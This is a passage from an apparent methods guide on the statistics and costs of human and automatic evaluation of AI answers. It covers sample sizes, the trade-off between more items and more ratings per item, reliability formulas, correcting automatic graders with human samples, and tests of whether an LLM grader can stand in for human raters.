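Strictness has a similar effect on comparisons between systems. Suppose two systems pass a lenient check on 95% and 93% of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

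$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

answers from each system, or about 2,210. If a stricter check gives pass rates of 60% and 50%, 385 answers are enough. The strict check would be cheaper even if it took three times as long per answer. But if it were so strict that the systems passed 3% and 2%, the evaluator would need about 3,820.

ClinConsensus provides limited evidence of this from real models. When Zheng and colleagues replaced simple averaging with their stricter formula, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 12.5 to 15.1 percentage points. Whether this made the ranking more reliable depends on how much the noise grew.

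### More items or more ratings?

After fixing the criteria, an evaluator has to divide the budget between items (N) and ratings per item (K). The best division depends on two kinds of variation. Between-item variance, $\sigma_b^2$, measures how much the items differ in the average score they would get from a very large panel. Within-item variance, $\sigma_w^2$, measures how much raters differ on the same item. If the items are a random sample and the raters' deviations are independent, the variance of the system's average score is

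$$V = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)$$

More ratings per item reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both.

Now let $c_0$ be the cost of preparing an item and $c_1$ the cost of one rating. The total budget is

$$B = N(c_0 + c_1K)$$

Solving this for N and substituting the result into the first formula gives

$$V = \frac{1}{B}\left(c_0\sigma_b^2 + c_1\sigma_w^2 + c_1\sigma_b^2K + \frac{c_0\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)$$

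Only the last two terms depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_0\,\sigma_w^2}{c_1\,\sigma_b^2}}$$

Extra ratings are therefore worth buying when items are expensive and raters disagree a lot. When the formula gives a value below 1, the evaluator should collect one rating per item.

Suppose an evaluator has $3,600 and each rating costs $2. Raters score answers from 1 to 5, with a within-item variance of 1 and a between-item variance of 0.5. The table shows the standard error of the average score (its typical distance from the true value) when items are free and when each item costs $16 to write and check.

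| Ratings per item | Free items | Standard error | $16 items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 0.029 | 200 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 900 | 0.033 | 180 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 450 | 0.041 | 150 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 180 | 0.058 | 100 | 0.077 |

One rating per item is best if items are free, and four are best if each item costs $16. In the $16 case, using two or ten ratings instead of four raises the standard error by less than 10%, so a rough estimate of the variances is good enough.

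Evaluators who test several systems on the same questions can divide the preparation cost among them. FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. If a human grader needed one hour per rating at the same pay, and the two variances were equal, the best K would be about six for one system ($\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$). With ten systems, the preparation time for each task works out to four hours per system, and the best K falls to two.

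### Evidence for one rating per item

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove a similar result in *Don't Label Twice* for comparing two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories. People label the items, and the classifier that matches more labels wins. With a large enough budget, the evaluator is most likely to pick the better classifier by collecting one label per item. They also checked billions of smaller cases by computer and found no exception.

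On a fixed budget, labeling more items once is a better way to compare two classifiers than collecting three labels per item. Suppose each label is right 80% of the time. A majority of three is then right 89.6% of the time, which raises the better classifier's expected lead per item by about a third. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. For any label accuracy above 50%, voting among three labels never raises the lead by more than half.

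The theorem has a few exceptions, including items that are expensive to obtain, as in the $16 case above. It also assumes labels are right more often than wrong on every item. If most raters wrongly believe that reheating destroys the toxin in rice, a majority vote will be wrong more often than a single rater. The theorem also defines the truth as the majority view of all possible raters, which doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to know how opinions divide.

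In real ratings of translations, too, rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems, with three translators judging each translation. They simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and measured stability as how often a repeated study would keep the order of every pair of systems that the original had separated significantly.

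Rankings also became much more stable when the same translator judged every system's version of a document; in the German data, stability roughly doubled. A strict translator then marks down every system instead of only the one she happened to receive. This needs no extra ratings, so it is a good first step for evaluators of model answers.

Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit less experienced raters. They also studied only rankings, so one rating per item may not be enough to show whether a system is good enough to release.

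### When each answer needs a reliable score

Some evaluations have to score individual answers reliably, for example to find the dangerous ones or to check an automatic grader item by item. Let $\rho_1$ be the reliability of a single rating, measured by the one-way intraclass correlation. In the notation above, it is $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of K ratings:

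$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, used it to plan a study of how creative people find drawings by language models. An earlier collection of human drawings had a single-rater reliability of 0.39 and typically eight ratings per drawing. The formula gives an average of eight ratings a reliability of

$$\frac{8 \times 0.39}{1 + 7 \times 0.39} \approx 0.84$$

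A different group of raters might agree less, so the researchers ran a pilot with 30 drawings. It gave a single-rater reliability of 0.33, with a lower confidence bound of 0.21. They wanted the average to reach at least 0.75, which requires

$$K \geq \frac{3(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1}$$

The pilot estimate gives a requirement of seven raters, and the lower bound gives 12. The study used 12. In the full study, the average of 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80, which corresponds to about 0.25 for a single rater. With seven raters, reliability would have been only about 0.70, below the target.

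Choosing 12 raters per drawing instead of seven was cautious but expensive. With 3,000 drawings and two questions about each, it raised the total from 42,000 ratings to 72,000. But the pilot was small, and a study that missed its target might have needed a second round of recruitment.

| Single-rater reliability | 3 raters | 8 raters | 12 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
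| 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

These figures are for judgements of creativity, on which people differ widely. Checking whether an answer about rice mentions cooling should take far fewer raters. Like any measure of agreement, the formula can't detect mistakes that all the raters share.

An evaluator who needs only a system's average score doesn't have to reach 0.75 on each item. Errors on individual items largely cancel over hundreds of answers, so a single rating per item can rank systems well even if it is an unreliable measure of any one answer.

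### When the spread of opinion matters

Collecting only one rating per item hides how much raters disagree. Suppose half of one system's answers would satisfy every rater and the rest would satisfy none, while each of a second system's answers would satisfy half the raters. With one rating per item, both systems pass about 50% of the time, and adding more items will not distinguish them.

Two ratings per answer would distinguish the two systems, because raters would always agree about the first system's answers and agree only half the time about the second's. Measuring how raters split on each answer takes many more ratings. If raters are evenly divided, the estimated share who pass an answer has a standard error of 0.29 with three ratings, 0.16 with ten and 0.05 with 100.

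Adding more items can't make up for a small panel when the goal is to measure how divided raters are on each answer. Three raters can never split evenly, so when raters overall are evenly divided on an answer, the share observed in a panel of three is off by 25 percentage points on average. The average error is about 12 points with ten raters and about four with 100. With three raters per item, averaging the errors over 10,000 items gives a more precise estimate of the 25-point error but doesn't reduce it.

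#### "Forest vs Tree"

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this trade-off by simulation. They began with four collections of real ratings:

- 107,620 social media comments, rated for toxicity by 17,280 people
- the 350 DICES chatbot conversations with the large American panel, rated for safety
- D3code, with 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness
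- 2,000 tweets about jobs, with five raters each, from which the researchers used two questions

For each collection, they fitted a statistical model of how opinions divide and used it to generate artificial items and ratings. They then compared two artificial systems with the human ratings. System A's answers had the same spread of opinion as the people's, while system B's spread was partly random noise. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and K from 1 to 500, and repeated each test 1,000 times.

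The table shows the smallest budget at which the test found A significantly better when noise made up 30% of B's spread. Accuracy compares only the majority verdicts, while total variation compares the full distribution of ratings on each item.

| Ratings | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) |
| D3code | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) |
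| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) |

For majority verdicts, it is usually better to collect one or two ratings per item on many items, as in Dorner and Hardt's theorem. The one question that was an exception has 12 possible answers, so a few raters may not reveal the most popular one. Comparing full distributions instead always took at least 40 raters per item, but never a larger total budget.

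Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, write in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that evaluators often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough with the right balance of items and raters. This is sound advice for measuring a range of opinion, but not for comparing majority verdicts, where one or two ratings per item mostly worked best in the simulation.

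The figure of 1,000 ratings also calls for caution, because at 120 ratings per item it covers only eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because B's fault affects every item to the same degree. A real model might fail only on questions about medicine, and eight items could easily include none. Each artificial system also gave K responses per item, so some of the benefit of a larger K may come from sampling the systems more often. The researchers could not afford to collect new ratings, so they have not tested their recommendations on any.

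Even within the simulation, the best number of ratings per item (K) depends on the statistical goal. When the metric was total variation, large panels were best at showing that A beat B, but one to eight ratings per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals for the size of A's lead.

An earlier simulation by some of the same researchers required many more ratings. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to tell two models apart by their average error on numerical scores. The requirement rose as the models became more alike. Evaluators should therefore run such a simulation with the smallest difference they care about instead of copying the figure of 1,000.

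#### The same raters across many items

*Forest vs Tree* treats each rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, one person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. Twenty ratings from one strict person therefore contain less information than one rating each from 20 people.

Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect, which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. If each rater judges m items and her ratings have a correlation of r after allowing for differences between items, the design effect on an average score is about

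$$D = 1 + (m-1)r$$

With 20 items per rater and a correlation of 0.1, D is 2.9, so 2,500 ratings are worth about 860 independent ones. If each rater judged 100 items instead, the 2,500 ratings would be worth only about 230.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They repeatedly drew items and raters from three of the four collections and tested whether an accurate artificial system beat a noisier one. For the toxicity comments, they compared picking raters separately for each comment with keeping together the batches of 20 comments that the same people had rated.

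| What the test compares | Ratings needed, raters drawn separately | Ratings needed, batches kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, recall, wins or KL-divergence | 500 | 2,500 |
| Mean absolute error, F1 or Jensen–Shannon distance | 500 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The multiples are approximate because the researchers tried only nine budgets, with none between 1,000 and 2,500. But every measure needed more ratings when the simulation tracked who gave them.

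The effect was smaller for DICES. Most budgets stayed the same when the researchers tracked raters across conversations, but the results became less certain, and precision no longer separated the systems even with 50,000 ratings. Smaller differences between systems were still harder to detect. With 20% noise instead of 30%, accuracy also failed to separate the systems at 50,000 ratings.

An evaluator therefore has to choose the panel's size as well as N and K. With more raters, each person's habits affect the results less, but each new rater needs training. In a comparison of systems, having each rater judge every system's answer to the same question also reduces the effect of those habits, without enlarging the panel.

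These two studies cover toxicity, offensiveness, safety and opinions about tweets, not factual answers. When careful raters can look up the right verdict, their ratings of the same answer should vary much less, and one or two may be enough. But ratings of answers like "a few days, though it depends" could vary more like those of the toxicity comments, because raters have good reasons to differ.

### Working out a real budget

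The cost of an evaluation is easiest to see in hours. Alseelawi and Aljumaily set out their plan for Qistas before running any model. For each system, people would judge 270 responses for loaded language, 150 for refusals and 180 as a calibration sample, making 600. Twelve systems would produce 7,200 responses. With two raters for each and 25 judgements an hour, the work comes to

$$\frac{7{,}200 \times 2}{25} = 576 \text{ hours}$$

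or more than seven full-time weeks for each of two raters.

They also list three cuts, in order:

1. Judging two repetitions of each loaded-language item instead of three reduces the total to about 490 hours.
2. A smaller calibration sample, allowed only after raters reach the required agreement, reduces it to about 432.
3. Testing ten systems instead of 12 reduces it to about 360.

None of these loosens a criterion. The authors also say they will set the budget before finalising the items and cut the evaluation to fit it. This is sensible, because evaluators who run out of money halfway may be tempted to rush the remaining ratings.

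The next table compares Qistas with GDPval and CQA-Eval, using the same assumed wage of $25 an hour throughout.

| Evaluation | Ratings | Time per rating | Total time | Cost at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qistas, 12 systems | 14,400 | 2.4 minutes | 576 hours | $14,400 |
| GDPval, one model | 1,980 | Over an hour | Over 1,980 hours | Over $49,500 |
| CQA-Eval, whole answers | 900 | 239 seconds | 60 hours | $1,494 |
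| CQA-Eval, by sentence | 900 | 460 seconds | 115 hours | $2,875 |

The actual cost could be much higher, because lawyers and physicians usually charge more than $25 an hour and the totals leave out training, item writing and adjudication. If the two Qistas raters disagreed on a fifth of the responses, a third rater working at the same speed would add about 58 hours.

In GDPval, using one expert per attempt instead of three would have saved about 1,320 hours per model, but it would have left OpenAI unable to measure how often its experts agreed.

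#### When a slower format pays for itself

In CQA-Eval, rating a whole answer cost about $1.66 per rater at the assumed wage, and rating it sentence by sentence cost $3.19. An evaluator can therefore judge almost twice as many whole answers for the same money. For estimating an average precisely, rating by sentence is worthwhile only if it reduces the total variance per answer by at least about 48%.

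That target is hard to meet because a better format reduces disagreement between raters but not the real differences between answers. With the variances from the earlier example and one rating per item, rating by sentence would have to remove 72% of the within-item variance to meet it.

In LongEval, judging summaries clause by clause reduced the variance between raters by 86% for stories and 62% for biomedical articles. At CQA-Eval's prices, these reductions suggest that this slower format would pay for itself on the stories but not on the articles. This is only a rough estimate, since it combines figures from two different studies.

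Precision is one reason to choose a slower format, and avoiding bias is another. In CQA-Eval, the format changed which source of answers ranked first on correctness. If the faster format favours long answers regardless of their accuracy, doubling the number of items will make the ranking more precise but won't remove the bias.

### Saving money without loosening the criteria

The simplest way to save money is to collect a third rating only when the first two differ, which gives the same verdicts as two-of-three voting. If two raters agree on 80% of 1,000 answers, the evaluator needs 2,200 ratings instead of 3,000.

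Averages of the recorded ratings are less trustworthy. Suppose 80% of all raters would pass an answer. If the first two raters agree, rating stops, and the recorded pass rate is 100% or 0%. Over many such answers, the recorded pass rate averages 83%, because two early passes are much more common than two early fails.

Pooling all the ratings creates a different bias, because disputed answers get a third rating and so count for more. If half the answers satisfy everyone and the other half divide raters evenly, the true pass rate is 75%, but the pooled ratings give 72%. Evaluators can avoid both problems by calculating averages and agreement from the first two ratings and using the third only to settle the verdict.

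Sending a random sample of agreed answers to a third rater would show how often the first two made the same mistake.

Rechecking only the failed answers is even cheaper, but it can only raise a system's score, because an answer then fails only if both raters fail it. In the earlier example of 200 answers, this rule gave a failure rate of 7% when the true rate was 10%. The first rater failed 34 answers, so the evaluator would pay for 234 ratings instead of 400 but would miss the four faulty answers that the first rater passed.

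#### Stopping when the verdict seems clear

Sequential rating extends this idea by adding ratings to an item until the verdict is clear enough. In *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), simulated labellers sorted images, and labelling stopped when the estimated confidence passed a threshold. The same budget then covered about 23% more images in one test and 50% more in another. The simulation used labellers of known accuracy and images with a right answer, so it probably overstates the savings with human raters and ambiguous answers.

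Suppose rating stops when one verdict leads by two votes. An answer that 60% of raters would pass then receives a Pass about 69% of the time, after an average of nearly four ratings. An answer that half of raters would pass also takes four ratings on average, but it never ends in a tie because rating continues until one side is ahead. An evaluator who wants to report disagreement needs to limit the number of ratings and mark answers as "unresolved" if they reach the limit without a two-vote lead.

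Sequential rating also costs the most for the items that extra ratings help least. If two raters disagree about the rice answer because the user named no country, four more raters won't know which country the user meant either. Reading the first two raters' reasons costs less and is more likely to help.

Some savings avoid these biases. An evaluator can rate every answer once and choose a random fifth for a second rating. For 1,000 answers, this takes 1,200 ratings and estimates agreement to within about six percentage points. Automatic graders can also reduce the number of answers people need to read. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for how many people still need to read, but it assumes the human ratings are correct.

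Evaluators should choose the stopping rule before seeing any results. If two systems are equally good, evaluators who test for a difference after each fifth of the ratings, and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, will declare a false winner about 14% of the time. Requiring a significance level of about 1.6% at each of the five checks lowers that risk to 5%.

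## Using automatic graders to save human time

An automatic grader can save more human time than any stopping rule, because it scores every answer while people rate only some of them. Evaluators divide the work between the grader and people in three main ways, each based on a different assumption about ambiguous answers.

| Division of labour | What people rate | Assumption about ambiguous answers |
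|---|---|---|
| Audit | A random sample of the answers the grader has scored | Too few to matter, or the grader treats them as people would |
| Routing | The answers the grader is unsure about | The grader is unsure whenever an answer is ambiguous |
| Correction | A random sample, used to adjust the grader's average | The raters' average verdict is the right standard, even when they split |

All three assumptions can fail on the rice question. If the grader and the raters all apply the American limit, an audit finds no errors, the grader has no uncertain cases to pass on, and the correction is zero.

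An audit can also mislead when nearly all the answers are good. If 95 of 100 audited answers are sound, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time and misses all five faulty answers. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google warns about this in its advice on auditing graders and recommends agreement measures that correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, one such measure, would be 0 here. As in tests of human agreement, people should also rate a separate batch of answers that are likely to fail.

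The worked examples in a grader's prompt can make the grader lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied these examples while keeping the graded answers fixed. When most examples showed accepted answers, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. When most showed rejected answers, the grader's verdicts stayed close to the human consensus. Evaluators should therefore include equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples.

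### Correcting the grader's average error

An audit measures the grader's errors but leaves them in the score. Prediction-powered inference uses the same human ratings to remove the average error. If $G_i$ is the grader's score for item i, $H_i$ is the human score, and people rate a random subset R of m items, the corrected average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in R}(H_i - G_i)$$

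Suppose a grader scores 2,000 answers and passes 78% of them. People then rate a random 200:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 144 | 16 |
| **Grader fails** | 4 | 36 |

The grader was too lenient 16 times and too strict four times, so the average difference is (4 − 16)/200, or −6 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is 78% − 6% = 72%. The human ratings alone would give 74%. The formula gives a lower rate because the grader passed 80% of the subset but only 78% of all the answers, which suggests that the subset was slightly easier than average.

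*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased and gives its variance. For Pass and Fail verdicts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d-b^2}{m}}$$

where p is the grader's pass rate, d is the share of items on which people and the grader differ, and b is the average difference. (This treats the two samples as separate.) In the example, d is 10% and the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the 200 human ratings alone. To reach 2.4 points without a grader, the evaluator would need about 350 human ratings.

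The saving depends on how well the grader matches people on individual answers. If the grader and people differed on 20% of answers, with the same average difference, the standard error would be 3.3 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the grader. PPI++, a refined version of the method, gives the grader less weight when it is less useful.

Grading more answers automatically reduces the variance without adding bias, according to *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), but the benefit is limited. In the example, even an unlimited supply of automatically graded answers would only lower the standard error from 2.4 to 2.2 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the subset graded by humans.

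#### Why the subset must be random

The correction works only if the grader's errors in the subset are typical of its errors elsewhere. Suppose the grader's pass rate matches the raters' on 1,500 clear answers but is 24 percentage points too high on the other 500. Over all 2,000 answers, it is 6 points too high.

If people rate only the doubtful answers, the evaluator subtracts 24 points from the original 78% and reports 54%, but if they rate only the clear ones, the evaluator subtracts nothing. Rating a random subset gives about 72%.

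An evaluator can still have people rate extra doubtful answers, which helps find faults. She then needs to take a random sample from each group and weight each group by its share of all answers. Here the correction is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−24) = −6 points, as before.

#### Why each system needs its own ratings

Measuring a grader's error rates on one system and using them to correct another system's score saves human ratings but can distort a comparison between the two. Suppose both systems answer 70% of questions correctly, and the grader passes 90% of right answers from either. It passes 20% of system A's wrong answers but 40% of system B's, perhaps because B writes more fluently. The raw pass rates are 69% for A and 75% for B. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives 70% and 79%, which widens the gap even though the systems are equally accurate.

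Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real biology questions. A shared correction made the better of two models look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. One of the graders passed one model's right answers only about 9 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, while the gap for the other model was 38 points. Fiedler recommends checking this gap for each system before trusting a corrected score.

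The Remote Labor Index shows what can happen when the systems improve. It measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as animations and floor plans, to a standard that a paying client would accept. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, its developers tuned an automatic grader to match the human acceptance rate on four earlier systems, then tried it on two newer ones:

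| System | Accepted by people | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The grader ranked the systems in much the same order as people did, so it could track relative progress, but it greatly overestimated how much work the newer systems could do.

The Center for AI Safety blames the gap on the grader's weak computer skills. To check a design, a grader has to open the files in professional software and use it well. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed. A grader that looks only at the picture will miss this. The explanation is plausible, but the tuning may also have contributed, because people had accepted so few of the earlier projects that the grader had few good examples to match. Graders that use software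 better may close some of the gap, but evaluators would still need new human ratings to confirm it.

### The alternative annotator test

Before handing work to a grader, an evaluator can test whether it is a reasonable substitute for one of the raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose this procedure:

1. At least three people and the grader rate the same 50 to 100 items, which takes 150 to 300 human ratings with three people.
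2. The evaluator sets one rater aside. On each item, she checks whether the grader or that rater better matches the remaining raters.
3. She calculates how often the grader does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
4. She tests whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the grader's lower cost.
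5. She repeats this for every rater and corrects for running several tests. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The suggested allowance, ε, is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, and this choice can decide the result. Suppose the grader does better than a rater on 10 of 100 items, worse on 15 and ties on 75, so that the grader does at least as well on 85% of items and the rater on 90%. The grader succeeds if ε is 0.2 but fails if it is 0.1, so the same ratings would justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. Experts get the larger allowance because they cost more, but this seems backwards for safety checks, where evaluators hire experts because mistakes are serious. Calderon and colleagues allow other values if the evaluator can justify them.

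They tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations, a task much like the evaluations discussed here. Results also varied by criterion. For replies to queer teenagers seeking support, every model passed on sensitivity, but all of them failed on four of the ten criteria. The models often struggled with criteria that needed emotional or contextual understanding, including completeness.

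A grader can pass the test even if its average score is wrong. In one set of summaries, experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, so a grader that always gave the top score would pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer scores in such cases.

#### Raters who disagree

The test is hardest to interpret when raters disagree. If the remaining raters contradict one another, chance largely determines whether the grader or the left-out rater matches them better, so a good grader may fail. A weak grader may also pass if the raters are so inconsistent that it looks no worse than they do.

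The test also favours graders that side with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the verdicts are separate categories, a grader that always returns the majority verdict gets a perfect score. Like any majority vote, such a grader would hide the British reading of the rice question if most raters were American.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) offer a version that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the grader's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt.

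Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when the raters' agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a grader that chose at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1. On the DICES safety ratings, where agreement was about 0.2, four models passed when compared with the whole pool of raters. Only one of them, Gemma-3-12B, passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. An evaluator who needs a grader to represent several groups should run the test within each group.

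### Long rule sets and complicated rubrics

Giving a grader many rules at once can change its verdicts. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether chatbot replies broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each model judged 500 conversations, once with all the rules together and once with each rule alone.

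In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the whole set, the two methods should agree, but they conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. The verdicts on most rules changed significantly, nearly always becoming more lenient. The graders' overall verdicts still matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same response, so an evaluator who read only that response would see no contradiction.

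Some of the growth may come from false alarms in the separate checks. If each check wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time, 57 independent checks would flag 44% of good replies. This can't explain the melatonin case or the shift on individual rules, but it means the separate verdicts aren't necessarily the correct ones. The study had no human verdicts to compare them with.

Telling the grader to go through every rule reduced the conflict for three models and increased it for two. Further training lowered one model's rate from 71% to 38%. Evaluators should therefore have people check a sample of replies from both methods before choosing one.

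Elaborate grading methods don't necessarily help either. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, compared five ways of applying a rubric. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from experts' scores, adjusted for the different scales, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Student essays | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks | Harmful requests |
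|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| One call per listed item | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| Prompt tuned by software | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

The single prompt was best or close to best in every column. Smaller models did somewhat better on the biology answers when they checked one item at a time, though this could be chance. These rubrics had at most 22 items per question, so the result doesn't show that a single prompt would work with 57 rules.

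The single-prompt grader also did at least as well as a small group of non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Its advantage was statistically significant for essays but not for biology, and only three non-experts rated each set. Dev and colleagues tested older models and treated the experts' scores as correct. Their results support using a grader in place of non-experts when a clear rubric exists, but experts still have to supply scores to check the grader against.

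### Ambiguous answers that still need people

Routing can save human time by sending people only the answers that seem to need them. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a system in which a grader gives a verdict only when its estimated confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the comparison to a stronger model. On a subset of Chatbot Arena's data, the system guaranteed over 80% agreement with people while judging almost 80% of the comparisons. An evaluator could send people the comparisons it left unjudged.

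That guarantee applies to average agreement across the answers the grader keeps. Suppose a grader keeps 1,000 answers, 900 clear and 100 ambiguous. If it agrees with people on 90% of the clear ones and none of the ambiguous ones, its overall agreement is 81%, which still meets an 80% target.

A grader's confidence may not show which answers are ambiguous, because it reflects how certain the grader is of its own verdict. A grader that applies only American advice can mark "a few days" correct with 99% confidence every time. Its confidence would fall only if it also applied the British reading. Omar and colleagues cite several studies in which models produced fluent or confident-sounding output that disagreed with experts.

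The features of a question are often a better guide. People should see answers when:

- **The question lacks a fact that changes the verdict.** The rice question with no country is an example.
- **The criterion depends on values.** Tone and acceptable risk are examples.
- **A serious omission is possible and no checklist exists.** Once an expert has added the missing point to the rubric, a grader can check for it.
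- **The grader can't inspect the work.** Someone has to open the 3D model or run the program.

Two different models can also grade the same answers, and people can read the ones where the models disagree. This finds some cases that checking one model's confidence would miss, but it doesn't find mistakes that both models make.

People should also rate a random sample of the answers the grader is confident about. If it is confident about 1,800 answers and people find no grading mistakes in a random 100, it could still be wrong about roughly 3% of them, or 54 answers. That error rate may be acceptable when comparing two systems, but not when the grader is the only check on dangerous advice.
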